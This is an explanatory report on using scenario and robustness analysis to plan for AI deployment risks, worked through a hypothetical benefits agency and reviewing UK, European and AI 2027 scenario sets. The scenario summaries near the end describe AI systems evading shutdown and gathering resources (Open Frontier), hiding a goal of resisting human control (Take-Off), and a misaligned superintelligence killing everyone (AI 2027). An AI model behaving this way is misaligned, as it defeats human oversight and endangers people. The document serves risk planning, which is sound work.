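# Scenario analysis and robustness analysis for anticipating risks from AI deployment

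## What are scenario analysis and robustness analysis, and how do they differ from forecasting?

Scenario analysis is a planning method in which people build several contrasting accounts of how the future could unfold and work out what each would mean for a decision. Each account is a scenario: internally consistent and plausible, but not a prediction. Robustness analysis is the comparison of strategies by how well they hold up across many scenarios, where a strategy is any course of action under consideration, such as a law, an investment or a deployment plan. Forecasting, the more familiar way of thinking ahead, estimates what will happen or how likely it is. Governments, companies and researchers now apply all three to artificial intelligence (AI). (Machine-learning engineers also use "robustness" for a model's ability to cope with odd inputs, which is a separate subject.)

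### One decision, three kinds of help

A hypothetical public agency pays housing and disability benefits. It must decide whether to let AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, handle claims. The agents would read the documents, check them against other records, and approve or refuse payment, under a contract running to 2030.

A forecaster would give the agency numbers, such as the probability that agents will match caseworkers' accuracy by 2028. Forecasters already publish such figures for AI in general. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. An official can use such a number to judge how seriously to take a hazard, but it doesn't show whether keeping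 more caseworkers would reduce the hazard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the US research organization RAND, lists this limitation among the reasons decision-makers have underused forecasts.

A set of scenarios would give the agency situations to think through. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, without assigning them probabilities. In one, "Augmented Growth", AI keeps improving, labour markets adapt and most systems are secure. In another, "Open Frontier", progress slows, but many people still lose work and security measures struggle to contain harms. In a third, "Transformation Economy", AI replaces humans in most tasks and job losses are widespread. Officials would ask how each scenario would affect their caseload. Open Frontier might bring more claims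 and more forged evidence, while Transformation Economy might bring a surge of honest claims from people who had never applied before.

To test robustness, the agency would build a payoff table, which gives the value of each strategy in each scenario. The figures below are invented and show how many of every 100 claims the agency decides correctly and on time.

| Strategy | Augmented Growth | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy |
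|---|---|---|---|
| Agents decide every claim | 97 | 60 | 95 |
| Agents approve; caseworkers decide refusals and doubtful cases | 94 | 86 | 88 |
| Caseworkers decide every claim | 80 | 70 | 45 |

An agency that thought Augmented Growth was the most likely future, and planned only for that, would hand every claim to the agents. If Open Frontier arrived instead, 40 claims in 100 would go wrong or run late. The mixed arrangement is the best strategy in only one scenario, but it handles at least 86 claims in 100 correctly and on time in all of them. Analysts have several rules for choosing a strategy from such a table. Some look at regret, which is how much worse a strategy does in a scenario than the best available strategy for that scenario. Others use robust satisficing, which means setting a minimum standard, such as 85 claims, and choosing the strategy that meets it in the most scenarios.

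A stress test checks whether one strategy still works in each of several demanding scenarios. A no-regret measure helps in most or all scenarios and does no serious harm in any. For the agency, one such measure might be keeping a readable record of the grounds for every refusal. A signpost is an indicator to watch, such as the share of refusals that claimants overturn on appeal, and a trigger is the value at which a prepared action starts. The agency might decide in advance that caseworkers will resume handling refusals once that share passes 10%.

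### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people have a sound basis for putting numbers on the odds, from uncertainty, where they don't. An insurer with long records of house fires faces risk. The benefits agency also faces risk when it estimates how many claimants will enter a wrong date of birth, because it has years of old forms to count. But it faces uncertainty about how fraudsters will attack a kind of agent that nobody has yet used for this purpose.

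A six-month pilot would turn some of the agency's uncertainty into risk by producing error rates, though it would not produce the odds of a new type of attack in 2029. The Government Office for Science argues that more data and calculation can resolve risk but not uncertainty, which is too strong in the agency's case.

Planners use "deep uncertainty" for the harder cases. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, at least one of three things: how the system works, what probabilities to give the key variables, and how to value the possible outcomes. The agency could easily face all three. Its engineers may disagree about whether the agents will make scattered errors or all make the same one at once. Nobody can give a defensible probability for the size of the caseload in 2030. A finance ministry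 may care most about wrongful payments, while a disability charity cares most about wrongful refusals. Data cannot settle that last dispute, which is enough by itself to make the uncertainty deep under RAND's definition. The narrower term "critical uncertainty" refers to a single factor, such as the speed of AI progress, that matters greatly to the decision and whose outcome is very uncertain.

### Starting from the strategy

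In most quantitative advice to governments, analysts use the evidence to make a best estimate of the future, then recommend the best action for that future. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) calls this "predict-then-act". The paper says the approach works well when predictions are accurate and uncontroversial, but can fail in two ways when they are not. The parties may argue over the projection and never choose a plan, or they may agree on a projection and choose a plan that fails when events turn out differently. Lempert and his colleagues developed an alternative at RAND.

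Their alternative, Robust Decision Making (RDM), reverses the order. Analysts begin with a plan, model it under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, and look for what the failures have in common. In 2007 RAND did this for a Southern California water agency whose long-range plan had ignored climate change. The plan missed its cost goal in about 120 of 200 modelled futures. Of the six factors the analysts varied, three had to coincide to produce the high costs: at least 10% less precipitation, a drop in the share of rain reaching the aquifers, and larger than expected climate effects on imported water. The managers could then guard against this specific combination without having to agree on a climate forecast.

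In a second case, the conclusion depended on one hidden assumption. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that renewal would cost taxpayers money. Both had assumed that, after a large attack, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied the compensated share from 0 to 100%, along with 16 other parameters, and found that almost any share above zero reversed the answer. RAND still used probabilities in this analysis. It took a commercial estimate of the likelihood of attack and asked how wrong that estimate would have to be before the conclusion changed. Whether planners could do without probabilities altogether is a separate and more disputed question.

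In the reverse order, the benefits agency would start with full automation and ask what conditions would make it fail. It might fail if attackers find a way to mislead the agents after the experienced caseworkers have left, though the agency might survive either condition alone. The agency could then keep a reserve of trained staff without first estimating how likely the attack is.

### Possible, plausible, probable and preferred futures

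People who work on the future commonly sort futures into four overlapping kinds. A possible future is anything that could happen, such as a solar storm that disables the agency's data centres for a year. A plausible future is one that someone can explain step by step how the present might lead to, such as a court ruling that forbids machines to refuse benefits. A probable future is one that current evidence favours, such as more claimants using AI to fill in their forms. A preferred future is one that somebody wants, such as every eligible person receiving money within a week. Preferred futures may be improbable, and the finance ministry and the charity may prefer different ones.

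Forecasters concentrate on probable futures, while scenario builders work mostly with plausible ones. This looser test is deliberate, because scenario builders want to include futures that officials would otherwise dismiss. The British scenarios also leave out any policy intervention by the UK government, so that departments can test policies against them. Take-Off, the fifth and most extreme scenario, therefore describes a world in which Britain has not responded, and the Office notes that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

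### Origins

Herman Kahn developed the scenario method at RAND and founded the Hudson Institute, another research organization, in 1961. Corporate planners then adopted the method. The oil company Shell introduced a computerized tool in 1965 to predict its financial flows, then dropped it in the early 1970s, partly because it feared the tool was suppressing debate (Cabanes, Roger and Doganova 2023, *Case study*). Meanwhile, Ted Newland, Pierre Wack and others at Shell had begun building alternative futures with the Hudson Institute's help, and their work became famous after the 1973 oil shock. Wack wanted scenarios to change how managers saw the world. He warned against sets of scenarios that vary along a single dimension, because readers will take the middle one as the forecast.

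The later field of decision making under deep uncertainty also uses contrasting futures, but explores them with computer models. A workshop can discuss only a handful of scenarios, and Lempert and colleagues say the choice of scenarios can seem arbitrary or biased. With a computer model, analysts can simulate thousands of futures and then pick out the few that matter to the decision. According to RAND, analysts in the field use varied methods but share a preference for policies that hold up across many futures and that planners can adjust as information arrives.

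### Why AI invites these methods

The main reason to use these methods for AI is that forecasts differ so widely. Most of them concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human intellectual work, though forecasters define it in many ways. Sarma and colleagues compared the main sources as of early 2026. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey the year before. Estimates on forecasting websites moved from about 2070 to about 2033 in some five years. In 2020, models that project when developers will have enough computing power gave a date of around 2050. When analysts updated them with recent trends, the date was around 2030.

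The camps still disagree in newer forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey from April and May 2026 that included superforecasters, people with strong records on short-term questions. Around mid-2026, the crowd's dates on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were far earlier than the survey's. The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on November 10 that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027.

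| Forecasters | Milestone | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Full automation of labor | 2116 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | High-level machine intelligence | 2047 |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | First "general" AI | November 2030 |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | First "weakly general" AI | September 2027 |
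| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

Definitions explain some of the spread, as the first two rows show. AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, defined high-level machine intelligence as unaided AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It defined full automation of labor as the point when machines could be built to do the same for any occupation. The two definitions sound almost the same, but the medians are 69 years apart, a gap due more to how people respond to survey wording than to anything about AI.

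Other forecasts still disagree after accounting for differences in definitions. The expert panel's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every professional occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In their November forecast, Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that a more demanding milestone, AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks, will be reached before 2028. The panel gave its easier target only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming that it is reached this century. The panel's requirements on cost and commercial availability explain some of the difference, as do six months of newer evidence, but they seem unlikely to explain a gap of a decade or more.

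Forecasters who share a model also disagree. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, gives three AI Futures Project members' forecasts for AI that could replace a leading company's software engineers. Their medians fell between late 2027 and early 2030, but the dates by which they were 90% confident fell in 2030, 2050 and 2070. Individual forecasts also move quickly. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months before *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), and was November 2027 by August. The group then inferred from an outside estimate of the pace of progress at the AI company Anthropic that AI was already speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% in the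 group's most aggressive model.

A benefits agency cannot settle this argument, and its contract runs to 2030, which falls within the disputed period. Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts as material for scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a contingency without first agreeing on its probability. Forecasting and scenario analysis can also be combined. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports expert forecasts of annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 under different assumptions about AI progress. The central figure was 1.65 million if progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. A health ministry could use both figures in its planning without predicting how fast AI will progress.

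A respectable opposing view is that some AI trends are steady enough to plan on directly. The computing power used to train leading models has grown roughly four- to sixfold a year since 2010. In their ranking of signals about AGI timing, Sarma and colleagues rate compute trends and capital investment "high" for robustness, and specific arrival dates "low". Robustness here means how consistent and independent each signal is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Short-range forecasts of capability also have a fair record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked a survey in which people had predicted scores on five tests related to AI research, and found that the median forecast was mostly right. The same forecasters did worse on economic and social questions. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, they underestimated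 AI companies' revenue growth and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

This is good evidence that planners should not use scenarios by default. If the agency only wants to know whether next year's models will read medical letters better than this year's, a forecast is enough. But the choice between agents and caseworkers depends on things that computing power does not determine, such as how many people will be claiming benefits in 2030, how fraudsters will adapt, and whether the courts will accept a machine's refusal of a claim.

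## How is a set of scenarios built?

If the benefits agency's caseload, the amount of fraud and the attitude of the courts can each turn out in two ways, the agency faces eight possible futures. With ten such factors, it would face 1,024. That is too many to plan for, so scenario builders discard the combinations that make no sense and then choose a few of the rest. They have careful methods for the first step but often make the final choice more loosely, and that choice can bias the agency's conclusions.

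### Two axes, four scenarios

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) publishes a guide to the simplest method of building scenarios, which uses only two drivers of change. Participants choose the two by weighing each driver's impact and uncertainty. They draw them as crossing axes, label the ends of each axis with opposite extremes, and write one scenario for each quarter of the grid. The UK Government's *Scenarios* (2024) is a worksheet for running a workshop that uses this method.

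The agency might build its scenarios around caseload and fraud. A large caseload with crude fraud would favour speed, while a small caseload with sophisticated fraud would favour caution. Court rulings would then be only a detail within each scenario, even though a single ruling could end the project.

A badly worded axis can also exclude a possible future. UNDP's example for the pace of AI adoption runs from "Rapid, equitable adoption" to "Slow, uneven adoption". Adoption that is both rapid and uneven, which many people worry about, does not fit on that axis. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a short guide from a network of arts and research studios, notes that the technique also tends to produce "exaggerated versions of the present".

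### Listing every combination

General morphological analysis can handle more factors. Analysts list a few possible outcomes for each factor, then rule out pairs of outcomes that cannot coexist. Ruling out a pair removes every combination that contains it, which is a quarter of all combinations if each factor has two outcomes. This saves more work as the number of factors grows. Nine two-outcome factors give 512 combinations but only 144 pairs to check.

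The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used this method for *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025). Its team started with 25 parameters and kept nine that were as causally independent of each other as possible. It dropped some because they were too early in the causal chain, such as a public backlash against AI, and others because they were consequences, such as job losses. The team turned the nine into yes-or-no questions, narrowed down the combinations of answers by examining pairs and triplets, and grouped the remaining combinations into about ten storylines. Twenty outside experts then gave feedback. CFG left out people with direct industry affiliations to keep the group independent of commercial interests, but this also excluded the people who know most about the companies' plans.

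CFG published its reasons for ruling out several futures. One reason was almost a matter of logic, since a single developer can hardly be a year ahead of all its rivals while the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. Another reason was a forecast. CFG ruled out futures in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy without AI that automates AI research, because governments would probably not make AI a security priority without it. But governments could race because they expect such systems, long before anyone has built them.

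CFG made a third cut for usefulness, leaving out futures with powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but no large-scale misuse. It excluded this combination "not because it is unlikely" but because CFG considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted a manageable number of scenarios. The choice is defensible, but a reader who saw only the finished scenarios could easily conclude that open models always lead to large-scale misuse.

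### Scoring how factors push each other

Ruling out incompatible pairs of outcomes is a crude test, because many outcomes can coexist but are unlikely to last together. Cross-impact balance, which Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, uses a score instead of a yes-or-no test. According to *Polyscene* (2026), a paper on scenario generation, analysts judge how each factor influences every other factor, test every combination, and keep those whose scores are internally consistent.

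Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, give the rule formally. Experts score each influence from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly supports). For a candidate scenario z, the total support for outcome l of factor j is

θ(j, l) = Σ C(i→j; zᵢ, l), summed over every factor i other than j

where zᵢ is the outcome of factor i in the scenario, and C is the score for how far that outcome supports outcome l. The scenario is consistent if, for every factor, the outcome it contains has at least as much support as any alternative.

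Suppose the agency considers a future with accurate agents, heavy fraud, and courts that accept machine refusals. Its experts think accurate agents would deter fraud, but permissive courts would encourage it a little, because the agency would automate more and give fraudsters a bigger target. The scores are invented.

| Influence on fraud | Heavy fraud | Light fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate agents | −2 | +2 |
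| Courts accept machine refusals | +1 | −1 |
| Total | −1 | +1 |

The combination fails because light fraud has more support than heavy fraud. A morphological analyst would probably have kept it, since accurate agents and heavy fraud don't contradict each other. The cross-impact analyst would change fraud to "light" and test again, checking the agents' accuracy and the courts' attitude in the same way, until no factor had a better-supported alternative.

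The extra precision takes a lot of work. With 15 factors of three outcomes each, experts must supply 1,890 scores, and there are over 14 million combinations to test. The method also favours stable futures. Ross and Ross acknowledge that it does not explicitly model a system moving from one regime to another. This is a serious limitation for AI, because many of the worst risks would arise during a rapid transition. Ross and Ross add that a combination can pass the test and still make an incoherent story.

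### Working backwards

In backcasting, planners start from an end state and ask how the world could get there. The UK Government's *Futures Toolkit* (2024) sets out seven steps for a group of 8 to 16 people, who need four to five hours over two workshops. They describe a preferred future, list how it differs from the present, and build a timeline in reverse by asking what had to happen before each event. They then mark each critical event as wholly, partly or not at all within their control. For those they control, they work out what to do now, who would gain or lose, and what stands in the way. They look for ways to influence the others. Finally, they write an action plan.

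If the agency wanted to be paying every eligible person within a week by 2030, it might find that its agents would first have to read medical letters reliably. Before that, hospitals might have to send the letters in a standard format, which the agency can request but not impose. Backcasting exposes such dependencies well, but it produces only one sequence of steps toward one goal, so the agency would still need contrasting scenarios to find out what could disrupt that sequence.

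### How the British government built its set

The Government Office for Science combined expert workshops with morphological analysis to build the scenarios in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* (2025), which it wrote in 2023 for that November's AI Safety Summit. Its team consulted over 70 experts, identified 27 uncertain factors, and clustered them into five critical uncertainties: AI capability, access to AI systems, safety, level of use, and global cooperation. The team defined two plausible extremes for each uncertainty in 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. It then tested each extreme against every other and eliminated combinations that were particularly implausible or incoherent, leaving 13. Experts voted to help identify the final five, which the team judged sufficiently diverse and interesting.

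Clustering kept the number of combinations down, since 27 two-way factors would have given more than 134 million. But factors in the same cluster had to change together. The "lower use" extreme, for example, combined less AI in daily life with businesses ignoring public opinion, although people might easily use AI heavily while businesses ignore their opinions. GO-Science called the two-way extremes an "unrealistically binary simplification" that was necessary to narrow the set, and it put detail back in when it wrote the narratives. It then scored each finished scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high).

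| 2023 scenario | Access | Safety | Capability | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

GO-Science's set of scenarios has two gaps. First, both scenarios with open access have poor safety, and all three with tightly controlled access have good safety, so a department testing a policy on open models could not tell whether openness or poor safety was causing a problem. CFG's set has a similar bias, though CFG disclosed it. Second, no scenario scores above 3 for cooperation. GO-Science lists stronger international collaboration among its "low regret" areas for policy, but it inferred the benefits from scenarios that lack it.

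With five factors that each have two extremes, it takes at least six scenarios to show every pair of extremes from different factors at least once, so any set of five must miss some. The builders could still have chosen which pairs to miss. Combining open and safe AI would have been a good pair to keep if they considered it plausible, because it is important to policy.

GO-Science left new UK government intervention out of this first set too, so that officials could test their own policies against the scenarios. Most of the experts thought a good outcome would require intervention, so GO-Science deliberately included no largely benign scenario in the 2023 set. It also conceded that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030. A company that wants to use the scenarios to prepare for new UK regulation would have to add that regulation to them.

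GO-Science warned that it might have missed some evidence and perspectives because experts developed and reviewed the scenarios quickly. It consulted members of the public only on the five finished scenarios, so their views could not affect which futures made the shortlist.

### What changed in 2026

For the June 2026 edition, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It kept the general method and most of the critical uncertainties. Peer reviewers' comments prompted the revisions. The main one was to separate labour displacement from adoption, which brought the number of uncertainties to six. The Office wanted to avoid confusing how widely people use AI with what it does to jobs. CFG had instead treated job loss as a consequence of more basic factors. The British version seems more useful to a benefits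 agency, whose caseload depends on whether AI replaces workers or assists them.

The Office also defined both ends of a five-point scale for each uncertainty. At 1 on labour displacement, AI mainly assists workers and creates many new roles; at 5, it mainly replaces them. The scores are relative to the present, so even a 1 on capability means systems substantially better than those of 2026. The scale therefore covers slow progress but not a halt, and a 1 in the new set does not mean the same as a 1 in the old one.

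Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, so judgement matters even more. The Office reports how many remained at each stage, from 32 to 13 to five, only for the original set. For the new set, it says the axes provided the framework and it added "Augmented Growth" to balance risks with opportunities. The scenarios are therefore no longer all gloomy, as they were in 2023. They still leave out UK policy but include other countries' policies, such as an agreement among allies on safety standards.

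The Office acknowledges that its scenarios generally assume more capable AI will be more widely adopted, and that law, culture or limited access could instead keep adoption low. The benefits agency would have to write its own scenario in which AI is very capable but few organizations are allowed to use it. This would be a valuable test, because the agency could spend heavily on agents and then find that a court had forbidden them.

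### How selection biases a set

The US National Planning Scenarios are a well-documented example of a lopsided set. The Homeland Security Council, a White House body, developed the 15 scenarios after the attacks of September 11, 2001, to show what the country should prepare for. Twelve were terrorist attacks, and the other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined the set in July 2005 and found that the Council's rule was to leave out any event for which the country already had well-developed and tested responses, or whose demands another scenario already covered. This excluded industrial accidents and floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster. *National Planning Scenarios* similarly explains that it omits severe accidents at nuclear power plants because federal rules already required thorough emergency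 plans for each plant.

Each exclusion was reasonable, but together they left a set that seemed to show which dangers matter most. Some state and local officials and outside experts complained to GAO that the scenarios did not reflect any assessment of risk. The Department of Homeland Security replied that it had not ranked the scenarios by risk because they only had to cover the full range of responses that emergency services might need.

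The Department had a point. It derived more than 1,600 tasks from the 15 scenarios, and from those tasks it derived 36 capabilities that emergency services should have. GAO found that 30 of the 36 applied to every type of emergency. Crews need to evacuate people, treat the injured and restore power whatever the cause. The bias remained mainly in prevention, where all five capabilities concerned terrorism. A skewed set of scenarios can therefore still produce a fairly balanced plan if planners use it to identify general capabilities. Using it to decide where money should go is more dangerous. GAO warned that it was unclear how the Department would set priorities among the gaps it found, since nobody had chosen the scenarios based on relative risk.

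In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) cite the American set as a warning and propose a more systematic way to choose scenarios. They cover four classes of threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-enabled biological threats, and AI-enabled cyber threats. For each class, they set three yes-or-no questions in advance, such as whether anyone intends the outcome, and look for one scenario for each of the eight combinations of answers.

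A grid makes omissions much easier to see than an expert vote does, because anyone can compare the collection with it. An outsider cannot tell why eight of the 13 British candidates lost. Mengesha and colleagues' collection has 28 scenarios for 32 combinations. As they acknowledge, the grid does not remove bias, because another team would choose other axes. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, they chose the more severe one. They also drew on published sources, so a future that nobody has written about would leave a gap.

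Voting has advantages too. Experts can reject a combination that looks sound on a grid but would teach officials nothing. They can also limit the total to five however many factors there are, whereas systematic sampling doubles the number of scenarios with every added two-way axis. A sensible compromise would be to generate candidates with the grid, let experts vote, and publish the rejected combinations with the reasons. Readers could then see whether experts rejected open and safe AI because they thought it impossible or because they found it uninteresting.

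### Language models as expert panels

Experts' time limits all these methods, and cross-impact balance most of all. Ross and Ross therefore had a large language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play a panel of five experts on Germany's energy transition to 2050, each with a field such as regulation, infrastructure or public behaviour. They instructed the panel to argue, record dissent and not agree too quickly, but required one decision on every item. The simulated experts chose 15 factors with three states each, scored the influences between them, and rated their confidence in each score from 1 to 5.

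The researchers then ran 10,000 simulations in five-year steps from 2025. In each run, they varied the influence scores at random, with larger variations where the panel had been less confident. A second simulated panel, with ten stakeholders such as industry and trade unions, narrowed the results to four pathways and selected one, in which Germany approaches net-zero emissions with little use of hydrogen. A third panel turned the selected pathway into numbers for energy models. The choice of a net-zero pathway is weak evidence about Germany's future, because the researchers instructed the simulated stakeholders to prefer pathways that reach net zero by 2050.

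Ross and Ross checked the work by adding random shocks to the influence scores and the simulations to see which scenarios remained. They also kept transcripts of more than 250,000 words so that others can trace each decision. The shocks show whether a result depends on small errors in the scores, but they cannot reveal an error common to all the scores. The paper reports no comparison with human experts.

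*Scalable Delphi* (2026) makes such a comparison for estimates of risk, between simulated panels of five experts and two human panels. A panel simulated by OpenAI's GPT-5.1 differed from one human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, while the two human panels differed from each other by 16.6. The model therefore closely matched one group's opinion in a case where the experts disagreed, and was at least 11.6 points away from the other group on average.

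A simulated panel may also not contain different points of view at all. In *Prompting for Policy* (2025), researchers gave a model over 2,000 invented personalities and had it answer 50 rounds of the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters. Its accuracy was competitive with the human forecasters', even for 2024 and 2025, which its training data did not cover. But the personality descriptions were "expendable", so a panel of five named specialists may offer little more variety than one forecaster answering five times.

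More careful descriptions can make simulated participants start with real differences. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) built personalities from real people's survey answers and ran 60 simulated debates. The simulated participants began further apart than human groups do. Debate brought them closer on which considerations mattered, nearly as much as it does for humans. It did not bring them closer on what to do, although human groups converge on that too. Ross and Ross's panel was told to end every discussion in consensus, so its agreement may be due more to that instruction than to the arguments.

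*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes simulated experts as a promising supplement to scarce human ones. It also lists their faults: they favour situations that are well represented in existing material, different models give inconsistent answers, and their answers are hard to validate when nobody knows the truth. The first fault is a particular problem here because scenario builders want futures that people have neglected. A benefits agency could still let a model draft the 1,890 influence scores, find the few dozen that determine which scenarios survive, and have its human experts concentrate on those.

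## What futures do the main AI scenarios describe, and how have they held up?

The Government Office for Science groups its five scenarios for 2030 by how far AI has advanced. In Slow Burn and Open Frontier, progress slows after 2028 and AI outperforms people at only a minority of cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, progress continues and AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all of them. The Office scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on its six critical uncertainties. A high score can indicate a worse outcome, since a 5 for displacement means that AI mainly replaces workers.

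| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

### The risks in the British set

Slow Burn has the mildest harms. A market correction in 2028 slows growth, agents sometimes delete people's emails, and hostile states use agents to argue with voters online. Firms adopt AI at about the pace of electrification in the early 20th century. The Office's main worry for the 2030s is that a sudden breakthrough could surprise institutions used to slow progress.

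In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable, but cheap open-weight models nearly match the best closed ones. Criminals and governments use them for hacking campaigns that run for weeks, and attackers generally outpace defenders. Operators occasionally lose control of AI systems altogether, and some of these systems gather resources and evade shutdown. The Office includes loss of control in one of its two slowest futures as well as in its fastest, so its scenarios do not limit that risk to superhuman AI.

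Augmented Growth is the most hopeful scenario. Dangerous incidents have pushed allied countries to agree on safety standards. The economy booms, and unemployment stays stable because people remain involved in most tasks. But workers lose skills they no longer practise and struggle when AI systems fail, and nobody can confirm that every country follows the standards.

In the Transformation Economy scenario, AI is equally capable but workers fare far worse. Two American companies dominate the market, British firms replace staff on a large scale, and only half of those replaced find new jobs. Unemployment rises to recession levels. Tax revenue falls while welfare spending rises, and much of the profit goes abroad. The AI systems mostly behave as intended, although criminals still misuse them.

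In Take-Off, training has given the leading AI system a goal of resisting human control, without its developers' knowledge. The system hides this goal, and people have given it control over critical systems because they fear losing an arms race with China. Humans nominally approve the big decisions, but they struggle to understand the system's recommendations and almost always accept them. A partnership between the US government and the leading American companies controls access to the best systems, and the public gets them about six months later.

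The new scores fix two gaps in the 2023 set. Take-Off combines poor security with tightly controlled access, whereas the 2023 scenarios paired poor security only with open access. Augmented Growth has the maximum score for cooperation, while no 2023 scenario scored above 3. Other gaps remain. No scenario combines very open access with good security. Extremely capable AI appears only in Take-Off, where security is at its worst, so a department that wants to prepare for very capable and well-behaved AI would have to write its own scenario. None of the five includes an agreed pause in AI development. The Office notes that its six uncertainties do not focus on social effects such as loneliness and job quality, and that shortages of energy and computing power could hold back adoption in many futures.

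### A European set with ten endings

*The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), covers a similar range in five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" to an intelligence explosion. It organizes them by whether automated AI research drives rapid progress or progress levels off, and by whether a single actor dominates advanced AI or several compete. Each scenario has two endings.

Plateau, the slow scenario, shows how the endings work. Developers run short of good training data, investors lose interest, and by 2027 the fictional company FrontierAI stakes its future on one enormous training run. In the ending called "A bright winter", the run brings only modest gains. AI stocks crash, but cheap and useful tools spread, and most people have time to adapt. In "Decentralised mayhem", the run succeeds. Four months later, another company releases an open-weight model that is nearly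 as good, and by December 2027 outsiders have removed its safeguards. Hackers then overwhelm small firms and local governments, until the major powers ban the publication of models trained above a certain scale.

The two endings share the same history until mid-2027, so a reader can trace their differences to the result of one training run. The British set doesn't allow this kind of comparison. Slow Burn and Open Frontier have the same capability score but differ on all five other uncertainties, so it's hard to say which of the five caused a policy to fail.

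In another of CFG's scenarios, Big AI, a few companies deploy capable agents that still need human oversight. A series of deepfake crises pushes the United States towards restricting open models, and investors demand closed ones. In one ending, tireless digital workers drive growth while human workers lose out. In the other, a handful of firms become too powerful for even governments to challenge. In the British equivalent, Transformation Economy, two companies hold nearly the whole market. It focuses on lost jobs and profits rather than the political power emphasised in Big AI.

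Both organizations advise governments that do not control the leading AI companies, and the danger of depending on someone else's technology comes up repeatedly in both sets of scenarios. Neither set includes a future in which little changes. CFG argues that existing AI is enough to change work and culture as it spreads. The British Office expects capabilities to keep rising in every scenario and the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated.

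### One story, worked out in detail

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a single story with specific dates rather than a set of scenarios. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In 2025, AI agents are impressive but unreliable. OpenBrain then focuses on AI that speeds up AI research, and during 2027 it progresses from fully automating coding to building superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The story has two endings. In one, a negotiated slowdown leads to a carefully managed future. In the other, the race continues and a superintelligence with the wrong goals kills everyone.

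The AI Futures Project's team drafted *AI 2027* one period at a time, each following from the last, until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started again. They aimed for predictive accuracy, which makes *AI 2027* closer to a forecast than to a scenario as the British government uses the term.

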